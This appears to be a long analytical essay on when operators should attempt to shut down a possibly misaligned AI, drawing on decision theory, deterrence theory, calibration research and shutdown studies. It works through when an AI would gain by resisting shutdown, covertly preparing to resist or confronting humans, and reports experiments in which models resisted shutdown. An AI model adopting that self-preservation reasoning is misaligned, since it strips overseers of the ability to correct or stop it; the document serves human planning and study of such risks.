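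The company could also use the week to investigate whether the system is misaligned. It is only 80 per cent sure that it is, and it values a harmless system at 100 if left alone and 70 if attacked. Learning for certain whether the system is misaligned would therefore be worth 6 points, while learning for certain whether the attempt would work against a misaligned system would be worth about 26. A company with time for only one investigation should examine its plan first, unless the diagnosis is much easier to check. This ranking depends on the values chosen, and certainty about the diagnosis would be worth far more if destroying a harmless system were a disaster.

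### The value of keeping an option open

Economists studying public projects that destroy natural land worked out a general version of this argument in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Building the road destroys the forest for good, but a planner who waits can still build the road later.

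Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now, develop it later or leave it alone. She knows what development would bring in the first period but not in the second. If she develops now, later information is useless to her because she cannot restore the land. If she waits and learns the later benefits, she can choose the better use. Her average result is E[max(W, D)], where W and D are the later benefits of wild and developed land and E means the average over everything she might learn. Without the information, she has to choose the use that is better on average, which gives her max(E[W], E[D]).

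The expected benefit of choosing after seeing the answer is at least as large as that of choosing before, and the difference is the option value. A planner who replaces each unknown benefit with its average leaves out this difference and will develop too readily. This is true even if the planner does not dislike risk.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild Mexican relative of maize that might yield a crop farmers need not replant every year. In their partly invented figures, preserving the land has a one-in-four chance of producing any benefit. The later benefits average $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop at once only if the first-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

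The replica test's option value to the company is 9 points, the gain from waiting with the test rather than waiting without it. Fisher and Hanemann use the term "value of information" only for what the test adds once the company has made the best choice about timing. If a week's delay loses 5 points, the value of information is 4 points for the test and zero for the log review, because the company should act without waiting for the review.

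According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, waiting has an option value only if the action is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and there is an opportunity to learn more. If the response team has no such opportunity, the irreversibility of a deletion still affects the values of success and failure, but it gives no further reason to wait.

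The information must also arrive whether or not the planner acts. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed it. Research on a wild plant can proceed without anyone clearing its habitat. But a response team may have to delete part of a system to find out how it reacts to deletion. In that case the company might learn more by erasing the copies in one data centre than by waiting. A limited attempt could then be better than a full one or none, but only if the company could still complete the operation afterwards.

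### When waiting can do permanent damage

The argument for keeping options open assumes that waiting preserves them. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains why this assumption often fails in environmental policy. A power station that installs equipment to clean its emissions cannot recover the money if the pollution proves less harmful than expected, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck calls avoiding such damage a "sunk benefit" of acting now. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, likewise find that irreversible costs and irreversible damage have opposite effects on when to act.

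No general rule determines which effect is stronger. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds that decision-makers should invest less at first if they may be unable to cut back later, and more if they may be unable to expand later. If they may be unable to do either, the right choice could be to invest more or less. According to Pindyck, both effects are larger when there is more uncertainty and when people can resolve it faster.

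The response team could lose from waiting in two ways. Its odds might fall gradually, for example because the system makes more copies each day. Or the system might escape during the week, which would end any chance of a successful attempt and leave the company with an outcome worth −60. The next table shows how much of either loss the company could accept before acting now became the better choice. The first column assumes that the delay lowers every estimate on which the company would act by the same number of percentage points. The second assumes that the system could escape only during the week of waiting, and that the chance of escape is unrelated to what the team learns.

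| Work done during the week | Largest acceptable fall in the odds | Largest acceptable risk of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Log review | 1.25 points | 1.2% |
| Replica test | 7.5 points | 7.4% |
| Search for copies | 16 points | 11.8% |

A 10 per cent risk of escape would therefore rule out waiting for the replica test but not waiting for the search. Unless the team expected to learn a great deal from a delay, waiting would be more reckless than acting now, even though many people would call a delay cautious if it had a 90 per cent chance of doing no harm.

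Waiting can also do very little harm. The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was still years from producing weapons-grade material when President Bush decided not to strike it. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that American officials therefore gave up little by continuing to study it. In the bin Laden case, by contrast, officials had run out of useful ways to learn more by spring 2011, and the risk that he would leave was growing.

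### When no further work can move the estimate

Suppose the team has read every log, tested its tool and searched every machine it can reach, and is confident that its estimate will not change. If the estimate is 70 per cent, the company should act, since waiting would provide no useful information. If it is 55 per cent, the company should not act, because the attempt is worth 28 and inaction is worth 40. Having a fixed estimate removes the informational reason to wait, but it does not lower the threshold for acting, which is 62.5 per cent in both cases.

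If the company will never know more than it does now, it has a reason to decide now, but it still needs a high enough chance of success to justify the attempt. Bernanke makes a similar point about business investment, that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision.

A leader who hears that the odds "won't get any better" should ask whether the team means that it can't learn more or that it can't improve the operation. A team with nothing left to learn may still be able to build a second deletion tool or win the cooperation of a data-centre operator. If that raised the chance of success from 70 to 80 per cent, the attempt would be worth 68 instead of 52, and this 16-point gain is larger than the value of any of the three investigations. A team may also have no way to improve its plan but still have a good deal to learn. For example, searching for copies doesn't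 change where they are, but the company can use the findings to decide whether to go ahead.

The company can also reduce the harm a failed attempt would do. Before the attempt, it could replace every password the system might have stolen and arrange for other companies to block its connections, so that a surviving copy would have less to exploit. If these precautions raised the value of failure from −60 to −20, the threshold would drop from 62.5 to 50 per cent. An attempt with a 55 per cent chance of success would then be worth 46 rather than 28, and the company should make it even though the odds had not improved.

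A good fallback also makes information less valuable, because mistakes do less harm. If failure scores −20, the log review is worth nothing, the replica test 3 points and the search 9. The replica test would no longer justify a delay that loses 5 points. At a 70 per cent chance of success, the fallback is worth 12 points, so the company should be willing to spend more time preparing it than it would have spent waiting for the test.

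Better containment, by contrast, raises the threshold. If engineers could restrict the system so well that leaving it running was worth 55 instead of 40, the threshold would rise to about 72 per cent, and the company should no longer make an attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success. The company would still be better off than before, because leaving the system running would be worth 55, while the attempt was worth only 52.

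A fallback may also fail, which planners can easily forget when they count on it. If the company's fallback would work only half the time, and the outcome would still be worth −60 if the fallback failed too, the average value of failure is −40. The threshold is then 57 per cent, so the company should not make the attempt with a 55 per cent chance.

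## When the target can anticipate the intervention

A rogue AI might detect preparations for a shutdown and change its behaviour in response, so the chance of success may depend partly on the evidence it has about its operators' plans. A tumour does not respond to a surgeon's plans, nor does a leaking oil well respond when engineers announce when they will cap it. In those cases, the chance of success depends on the problem and the skill of the people dealing with it.

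In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by looking at the chance of rain, but a driver tempted to speed faces police who choose their patrols with drivers in mind. Suppose speeding is worth 10 to a driver and the fine is 100, so speeding is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a patrol is below 10 per cent. Suppose also that patrolling is worthwhile for the police only if more than a quarter of drivers speed. In equilibrium, the chance of meeting a patrol is 10 per cent and a quarter of drivers speed. If the government doubles the fine, the police patrol half as often in the new equilibrium, and a quarter of drivers still speed. An analyst who took the patrols as fixed would have expected speeding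 to stop. More generally, Tsebelis argues that where no pair of fixed choices is stable, changing one side's payoffs changes the other side's behaviour.

### Mutual fear of a first strike

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), by the economist Thomas Schelling, examines how expectations can lead to violence that nobody wants. It later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Each may also fear that the other fears him, and so on. Schelling asked whether these layers of fear could turn a small danger into a large one among people who reason correctly.

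In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once each gets 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back and their fears add nothing to the original danger. If one side's chance rises above 50 per cent, the other does better by attacking first. Both sides can work this out, so both attack. The danger therefore either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty.

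Schelling found gradual spirals when he changed the assumptions. A householder becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, which frightens the burglar. Governments that rely on imperfect warning systems can behave the same way without panicking. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will respond on less evidence, so it becomes more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. Its rival then has more to fear and may also respond on less evidence.

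*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows that calm and rational players can also fall into a spiral if they do not know each other's preferences. Suppose each player loses a privately known amount by attacking, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings a gain of 1, and being attacked while peaceful brings a loss of 9. Only the 10 per cent of players whose loss from attacking is below 1 would attack an opponent they knew to be peaceful. But the risk of meeting one of them makes attacking worthwhile for anyone whose loss from attacking is below 1.8, so 18 per cent would now attack. That higher risk raises the share to about 24 per cent, and the process continues until half of all players attack.

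Talking can sometimes stop the spiral, although aggressive players also have a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if true aggressors are rare enough, exchanging messages can prevent almost all conflict, even where everyone would otherwise attack. Operators who tried to reassure an AI system would face the same difficulty in being believed, since they would have the most reason to reassure it just before a shutdown.

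### When resistance would pay

A hypothetical system values continued operation at 100 and shutdown at 0. Resisting shutdown would succeed 30 per cent of the time and reduce the value of the outcome by 5 whether or not it succeeded, so resisting is worth 25 on average. Doing nothing is worth 100 × (1 − q) on average, where q is the chance of shutdown if the system does not resist. Resisting is therefore better when q exceeds 75 per cent. With the same values, the system would comply if it estimated q at 70 per cent and resist if it estimated q at 80 per cent.

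In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) derived the same kind of threshold for nuclear war. He called it the "critical risk", the expected chance of an enemy attack above which a government would rather strike first. It equals the difference in value between peace and striking first, divided by the difference in value between peace and being struck first. For the invented system, that is (100 − 25) / (100 − 0), or 75%.

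Ellsberg wanted American planners to ask how each new weapon would affect the Soviet Union's critical risk. Missiles at fixed, exposed sites in Europe would lower it, because they would make an American first strike more damaging and the Soviet Union could easily destroy them by attacking first. Weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, would raise the critical risk, because the Soviet Union would gain less by striking first.

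The AI system's operators could likewise raise its threshold by making their control harder to defeat. If resistance worked only 10 per cent of the time, resisting would be worth 5 and the threshold would be 95 per cent. Keeping an archived copy might also help. If the system valued a reversible shutdown at 85 rather than 0, successful resistance would gain it only 15. A 30 per cent chance of gaining 15 is worth 4.5, which is less than what it would lose by resisting, so the system would comply even if it were certain of a shutdown.

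The 75 per cent figure depends on the assumption that resisting always provokes a confrontation, even if the operators had not planned a shutdown. If the system could prepare to resist unnoticed, it would lose only 5 if no shutdown came. Preparing would then be worthwhile once the chance of shutdown exceeded about 17 per cent. Operators who can detect resistance early therefore have an advantage even before they respond to it.

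### An estimate that assumes surprise

The operators' response team estimates that its plan has a 90 per cent chance of success if the system does not resist and a 70 per cent chance if it does. If the company has the better containment described earlier, its threshold is about 72 per cent, so it should make the attempt if it will take the system by surprise and hold off if the system is certain to resist.

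A leader who hears only "90 per cent" could approve the plan on Monday for use on Friday without knowing that the figure depends on surprise. If the system's estimate of the chance of shutdown rises from 70 to 80 per cent on Wednesday, the plan's chance of success drops from 90 to 70 per cent, even though the team's tools and the network have not changed.

If the team can't tell whether the system expects the intervention, it can average the two figures, weighting each by the probability that it applies, as it would if it doubted a data-centre operator's cooperation. The company should then go ahead unless it is more than about 90 per cent sure that the system will resist.

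Preparing for an intervention can make it less likely to succeed if the target notices. Another week of rehearsal might raise a surprise attempt's chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent, but if the rehearsal gave the plan away, the team would lose twenty points, more than the five it stood to gain. The earlier calculations about waiting for a test assumed that the system would learn nothing from the test. That may be true of a trial on an isolated replica, but it may not be true of a search of machines that the system can observe. If a company publishes a rule that it will shut down any system that fails a certain evaluation, a system that has failed can infer that a shutdown is almost certain, but one that has passed has less reason to resist.

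Analysts of terrorism have argued about whether conventional methods can handle such opponents. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, report a National Research Council committee's objection that assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks is problematic because terrorists adapt. According to Rios and Rios Insua, Ezell and colleagues nevertheless defend event trees, which divide an attack into steps and give each step a probability. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject this approach because terrorists gather information and compare options before they act. They add that an estimate of an adversary's behaviour can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses that estimate. For example, attackers who know which site a government considers the most likely target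 can choose a different one.

The objection is strongest when the response team gives a single estimate for all conditions. The team can instead give one estimate for a surprise attempt and another for an attempt that meets resistance, and say which it expects and why. It should also keep those estimates where the system cannot read them.

### A model of confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models when a misaligned agent would gain by permanently removing human control. The agent earns one unit of reward for each time step it keeps running. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with a fixed probability p per step. If it confronts them instead, it loses C units of reward plus the reward for one step, but it always succeeds and permanently ends the risk of shutdown. The agent values a reward one step later at γ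 times its present value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

Cooperation is then worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and immediate confrontation is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C. Confrontation is worth more if C is less than γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)). The table gives three of Saklakov's examples. Its second row shows the result of raising the shutdown risk in the first example.

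| Discount factor γ | Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Value of confronting, before C | Highest C worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 16.8 | 99 | 82.2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.3 | 1 | None |

A patient agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1 per cent risk of shutdown. If nervous operators raised the risk to 5 per cent, it would give up 82 steps' worth. An agent that cares little about the future would not confront the operators even at a 50 per cent risk.

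Saklakov then lets the humans choose between trusting the agent and shutting it down first. His main theorem is that there can be no stable peace if the agent loses nothing by confronting them, because humans who understand its incentives will shut it down first. If confrontation would make the agent worse off, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because humans who doubt the agent's intentions may still shut it down.

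Much of this depends on assuming that confrontation always succeeds. If it instead succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as resistance did in the invented example, and failure means shutdown, confrontation is worth 29.7 to the patient agent before subtracting its cost. The agent then does better by cooperating if the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, it would still confront the humans if the cost were below about 13.

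The theorem also assumes that the risk of shutdown stays the same when the humans decide to trust the agent. If trust meant that they would never shut it down, cooperation would be worth 100 to the patient agent and confrontation at most 99, so confrontation would be a mistake at any level of patience. The obstacle to peace would be that operators cannot easily make a promise never to shut the agent down believable, and often should not make one. Saklakov acknowledges that the humans' plans would affect the agent's incentives but leaves this effect out of the formal model.

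The model also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, although Saklakov argues in the same paper that calculating an advanced agent's incentives could be computationally infeasible. His result that aligned agents never confront humans follows directly from his definition of alignment, which gives such agents an enormous cost of confrontation. The model can show how patience, risk and cost interact, but he does not estimate γ, p or C for any existing system, so it does not give a response team a figure for the chance that its own system will resist.

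### How hard shutdown would be

Formal work on this problem goes back at least to the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In that model, a standard rational agent disables its off switch unless it has incentives to leave the switch alone or is uncertain about what people want. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone because a human's decision to switch it off is evidence that continuing would be bad. Sven Neth challenged this conclusion in 2025.

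Many arguments for existential risk rely on the claim that it would be difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that four standard arguments for this claim need substantial further assumptions or evidence.

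One argument is that agents would resist shutdown because they can achieve most goals more easily if they keep running. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that some of them may conflict with self-preservation. An existential catastrophe would also frustrate many goals. To conclude that agents would resist shutdown even at the risk of such a catastrophe, one has to assume that they care little about human welfare or that their other goals outweigh it.

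The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved, under six assumptions, that an agent will try to prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down can change what the agent expects. Suppose an agent values normal operation at 100, a catastrophe at −1,000 and shutdown at 0. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, continuing has an expected value of 89. If an urgent warning from its operators raises that chance to 20 per cent, the expected value falls to −120 and the agent should shut down. The agent might also object to disobedience itself, which would violate one of Thornley's assumptions. Both replies require an agent that cares about what people care about, so they would not help against an agent that also valued the catastrophe at 100.

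Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it covered. For a sufficiently patient agent, each set of goals that favours shutdown in a new situation then has one or more equally likely counterparts, possibly very many, that favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, because current models apply much of what they learn to unfamiliar cases. His criticism also bears on Saklakov's claim that almost any misaligned agent would try to avoid shutdown, since that claim relies on a theorem about randomly chosen goals.

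The remaining argument is empirical. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions, resistance disappeared. Thorstad points out that the study used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Because o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all date from 2025, the rates may not apply to later systems. The large effect of wording suggests that operators should test the exact request they plan to use on the system.

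Thorstad's criticisms do not show that shutdown would be easy. They leave open how likely training is to produce the kind of agent Saklakov describes, which has no regard for people and can reliably defeat them. They also concern existential catastrophe, but a company may need to stop a system that threatens much less harm.

The answer affects how much performance developers should give up for safety. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents in simple grid games to be indifferent to how long they keep running. In the invented example, such a system would have no reason to resist, however likely it thought shutdown was. Thorstad objects to the loss of performance, which he calls a "safety tax". In one game, an agent can collect more coins by running for five steps instead of two. An ordinary agent learns to do so, but an indifferent one does so only about half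 the time, however many coins it gives up.

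## How estimates are made and how accurate they prove

The response team's 70 per cent may be an experienced engineer's judgment. The team may also get the figure by counting how often similar attempts have worked, trying the plan on a replica, or estimating each step's chance of success and multiplying the results. Most real estimates mix these methods.

### Ways of producing a number

Surgeons call unaided judgement "gestalt". *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining clinical information in one's head. A surgeon may weigh a patient's age and other illnesses along with things that no form records, such as how the patient looks. Gestalt needs no earlier cases, so it can be used even for an action that nobody has tried. But two surgeons can weigh the same facts differently, and the same surgeon's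 judgement can change with mood.

Counting past attempts removes that problem, but somebody still has to decide which attempts are similar enough to count. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, gives an example from the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. The count included new designs whose faults engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the count covered unmanned rockets, and said a manned vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it should be.

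A response team would have even more room for argument. It could count past removals of malicious software from company networks, but most of that software could not reason about the people removing it.

Testing gives evidence about the plan itself. By 1986 the shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess implies a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission. He could make that estimate because the engines had run for so long, whereas a few perfect rehearsals are much weaker evidence. A deletion tool that fails one time in five still has a 33 per cent chance of passing five rehearsals in a row.

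Engineers who cannot test a whole system often use probabilistic risk assessment. NASA (2016) describes this as asking what can go wrong, how likely each event is, and what its consequences would be. The simplest version for a plan treats the plan as a chain of steps that must all succeed.

### Multiplying the chances of each step

Suppose the response team's plan has three steps. The team estimates a 90 per cent chance of finding every copy of the system, an 80 per cent chance of stopping them all at the same time, and an 85 per cent chance of preventing anything from restoring them. The plan's overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.612, or about 61 per cent. Although each step seems likely to work, the overall chance is just below the company's original threshold of 62.5 per cent.

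A chain of estimates lets each specialist judge only the step she knows about, but it also compounds small errors. If all three figures behind the 61 per cent are five points too high, the real chance is 51 per cent. Forgetting a step has the same effect as treating it as certain to succeed. If the plan also needs help from a cloud provider that has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating, the estimate should have been 49 per cent instead of 61.

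Multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each one is the chance that a step works given that the earlier steps have worked. Teams often estimate the steps separately instead, and the plan's chance of success then depends on whether the failures have a common cause. If the causes are unrelated, the plan works 61 per cent of the time. If every failure happens because the system has been reading the team's messages, the steps tend to fail together, and the plan could work as often as its weakest step, 80 per cent of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, the chances of failure add up to 45 per cent and the plan works 55 per cent of the time. The three figures are therefore compatible with any chance of success from 55 to 80 per cent, a range that includes the company's threshold.

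A backup is much less useful if it fails for the same reason as the original. Suppose a team has two deletion tools, each of which fails 20 per cent of the time, and needs only one of them to work. If the failures are unrelated, both tools fail 4 per cent of the time. If each tool fails whenever the team's list of machines is wrong, and only then, both fail 20 per cent of the time and the second tool adds nothing.

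Feynman describes four identical computers on the space shuttle that compared their results and shut out any machine that disagreed. They all ran the same program, so comparing them could reveal a broken computer but not a mistake in the program. According to a presentation on the shuttle's software by Orr (2015), NASA later put the chance that a software error would kill the crew during the first flight's ascent at 1 in 600. An estimate made by multiplying the failure rates of four separate computers would have left out that risk.

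A shared cause can also make the overall estimate too high when the estimate for every step assumes that it is absent. Suppose the figures of 90, 80 and 85 per cent all assume that the system cannot read the team's messages, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it can. If it can, the chances of the three steps fall to 60, 50 and 50 per cent, and the whole plan has a 15 per cent chance. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 61 + 0.2 × 15, or 52 per cent rather than 61. Specialists who check only their own steps may not notice the mistake, because each relies on the same assumption.

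### Checking an estimate for a single attempt

Researchers judge a one-off estimate by how well the same person or method has done on many estimates. They look first at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls things 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent of them happen. Checking this takes many cases, because 20 attempts that each have a 70 per cent chance of success could easily produce anything from 10 to 18 successes.

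Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half the statements on a list are true, a person who answers "50 per cent" to all of them is perfectly calibrated but has not helped anyone tell the true statements from the false ones. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, an ability researchers call discrimination.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the attempt succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

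The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the real chance is p and a forecaster states s, her average score is

p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

A forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first reflects the uncertainty of the outcome, which she cannot change, and the second is zero only when she states the real chance. If an attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success, a forecaster who says 70 per cent averages 0.21, while one who says either 90 or 50 per cent averages 0.25.

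Consistency tests can find mistakes in estimates before anyone knows the outcome. A leader could ask half of her advisers, chosen at random, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and the other half how likely it is to fail. If the groups are large enough, the two averages should add up to about 100 per cent. A total of 110 would reveal a mistake, but estimates that add up to 100 can still be inaccurate.

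Leaders can also ask for independent estimates. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. NASA's management said 1 in 100,000, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. An official who saw only one of these figures would not have known how much the experts disagreed, although the spread did not show who was right.

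A red team goes further by looking for faults. A separate group took an adversarial attitude to the shuttle's software developers and tested each program as if it were a customer. It found unexpected errors only about six times, and NASA studied the origin of each. Feynman thought the system was of the highest quality. The group could prove the developers wrong by running the program, but a red team that reviews a single judgement, as one did with the evidence on bin Laden's location, can usually offer only another judgement.

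### Nearly two thousand security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports the largest public test of security officials' estimates. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States between 2015 and 2023, and about three-quarters were on active military duty. In most groups more than 90 per cent took part, so the results do not come only from people who enjoy such tests.

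Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they called 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they called 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared them with more than 2,000 volunteers who forecast world events in the Good Judgment Project, and with 775 people recruited online who took the same survey as one group of officials.

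| Stated chance | True for security officials | True for Good Judgment Project | True for online recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The volunteers answered different questions, so their better results do not prove they were better judges. The comparison with the online recruits is closer, and it gives little sign that a career in security improved the officials' calibration.

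The average official had a Brier score of 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" every time. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96 per cent of them would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain.

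He also tested whether the participants' estimates were consistent. For example, half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the rest estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent. The officials tended to believe whichever version they read. A leader who asks only for the chance that a plan will work may therefore get a higher figure than if she also asked for the chance that it will fail.

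Friedman then tested a simple remedy. He randomly chose some officials to read a description of how overconfident earlier groups had been. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from being less certain. The gain was large for a description that took an average of two minutes to read, but those who read it still did worse on average than if they had answered "50 per cent" throughout. Each official took only one survey, so the study could not measure how long the effect lasts.

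If the company's response team were as overconfident as these officials, even a stated 95 per cent would mean a real chance of only 62 per cent, just below the threshold. But the officials answered quickly, on subjects they might never have studied. Professional analysts who work on a question for weeks may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. He also cites one of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved over time. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

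The survey results are most relevant to estimates made in hurried meetings. Friedman found the same bias when officials used words instead of numbers, so avoiding percentages would not help. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. The forecasts were even more overconfident than the judgements about facts, although Friedman could not be sure that the two kinds of question were equally difficult.

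### Surgeons and their patients

Nobody can undo an operation, but surgeons perform so many that researchers can compare the surgeons' predictions with the outcomes. Yang and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of 33,657 patients. In nine of them, surgeons directly predicted deaths after operations. The next table lists the six studies in which the reviewers could compare the average prediction with the actual death rate. A ratio above 1 means the surgeons or the risk-scoring tool predicted more deaths than occurred.

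| Operations | Patients | Actual death rate | Surgeons' ratio | Scoring tool's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 5,099 | 3% | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Heart surgery | 317 | 5% | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Heart surgery | 181 | 6% | 1.97 | 1.23 |
| Leg amputation | 537 | 10% | 1.81 (consultants) | Several tools |
| General surgery, from written cases | 150 | 17% | 2.19 | 0.98 |
| Heart and chest surgery, from written cases | 30 | 7% | 0.68 | 1.72 |

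Unlike the security officials, the surgeons were too pessimistic, predicting too many deaths in every study except the smallest. An earlier review, *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (2019), reported the same error in all but one of its studies. For the 150 written cases, the surgeons' average prediction implied that about 63 per cent of patients would survive, but 83 per cent did. Someone who required a 75 per cent chance of survival would have wrongly refused an average operation in that group.

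Some of the pessimism may have been useful. A surgeon who expects trouble can prepare for it, and this may save a patient she expected to die. Her estimate of the risk would then look too high, even if it was right when she made it.

The surgeons were better at telling which patients were in more danger. Researchers measure this with the C-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had received a higher risk estimate than one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The surgeons scored between 0.70 and 0.90, but in every study at least one scoring tool ranked patients better. Tools that combined a surgeon's judgement with other data ranked them best, perhaps because surgeons notice things that a standard form leaves out. Researchers have also tested in a trial whether surgeons decide differently when they see a tool's estimate.

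In the study of 5,099 heart patients, surgeons gave one prediction for each patient without specifying a period, and the researchers compared the predictions with deaths over three periods. The surgeons predicted 1.64 times as many deaths as occurred within 30 days, which was too pessimistic. The same predictions were too optimistic over longer periods, at 0.76 times the number of deaths within a year and only 0.29 times the number within five years.

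Surgeons can also be too optimistic. In *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery*, three surgeons all underestimated the risk of complications, while a statistical model overestimated it. One surgeon's median estimate was 55 per cent both for patients who later had complications and for those who did not. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that surgeons become more accurate with experience, and that they may predict complications better for planned operations than for emergencies. An attempt against a rogue AI would probably be an emergency, and nobody would have experience of making one.

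### The Space Shuttle

Before the loss of Challenger, estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. According to Feynman, the working engineers gave the higher estimate and management gave the lower one. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a later NASA director who put the agency's earlier estimate at 1 in 10,000. The exact official figure is therefore uncertain, but both versions are far below the engineers' estimate.

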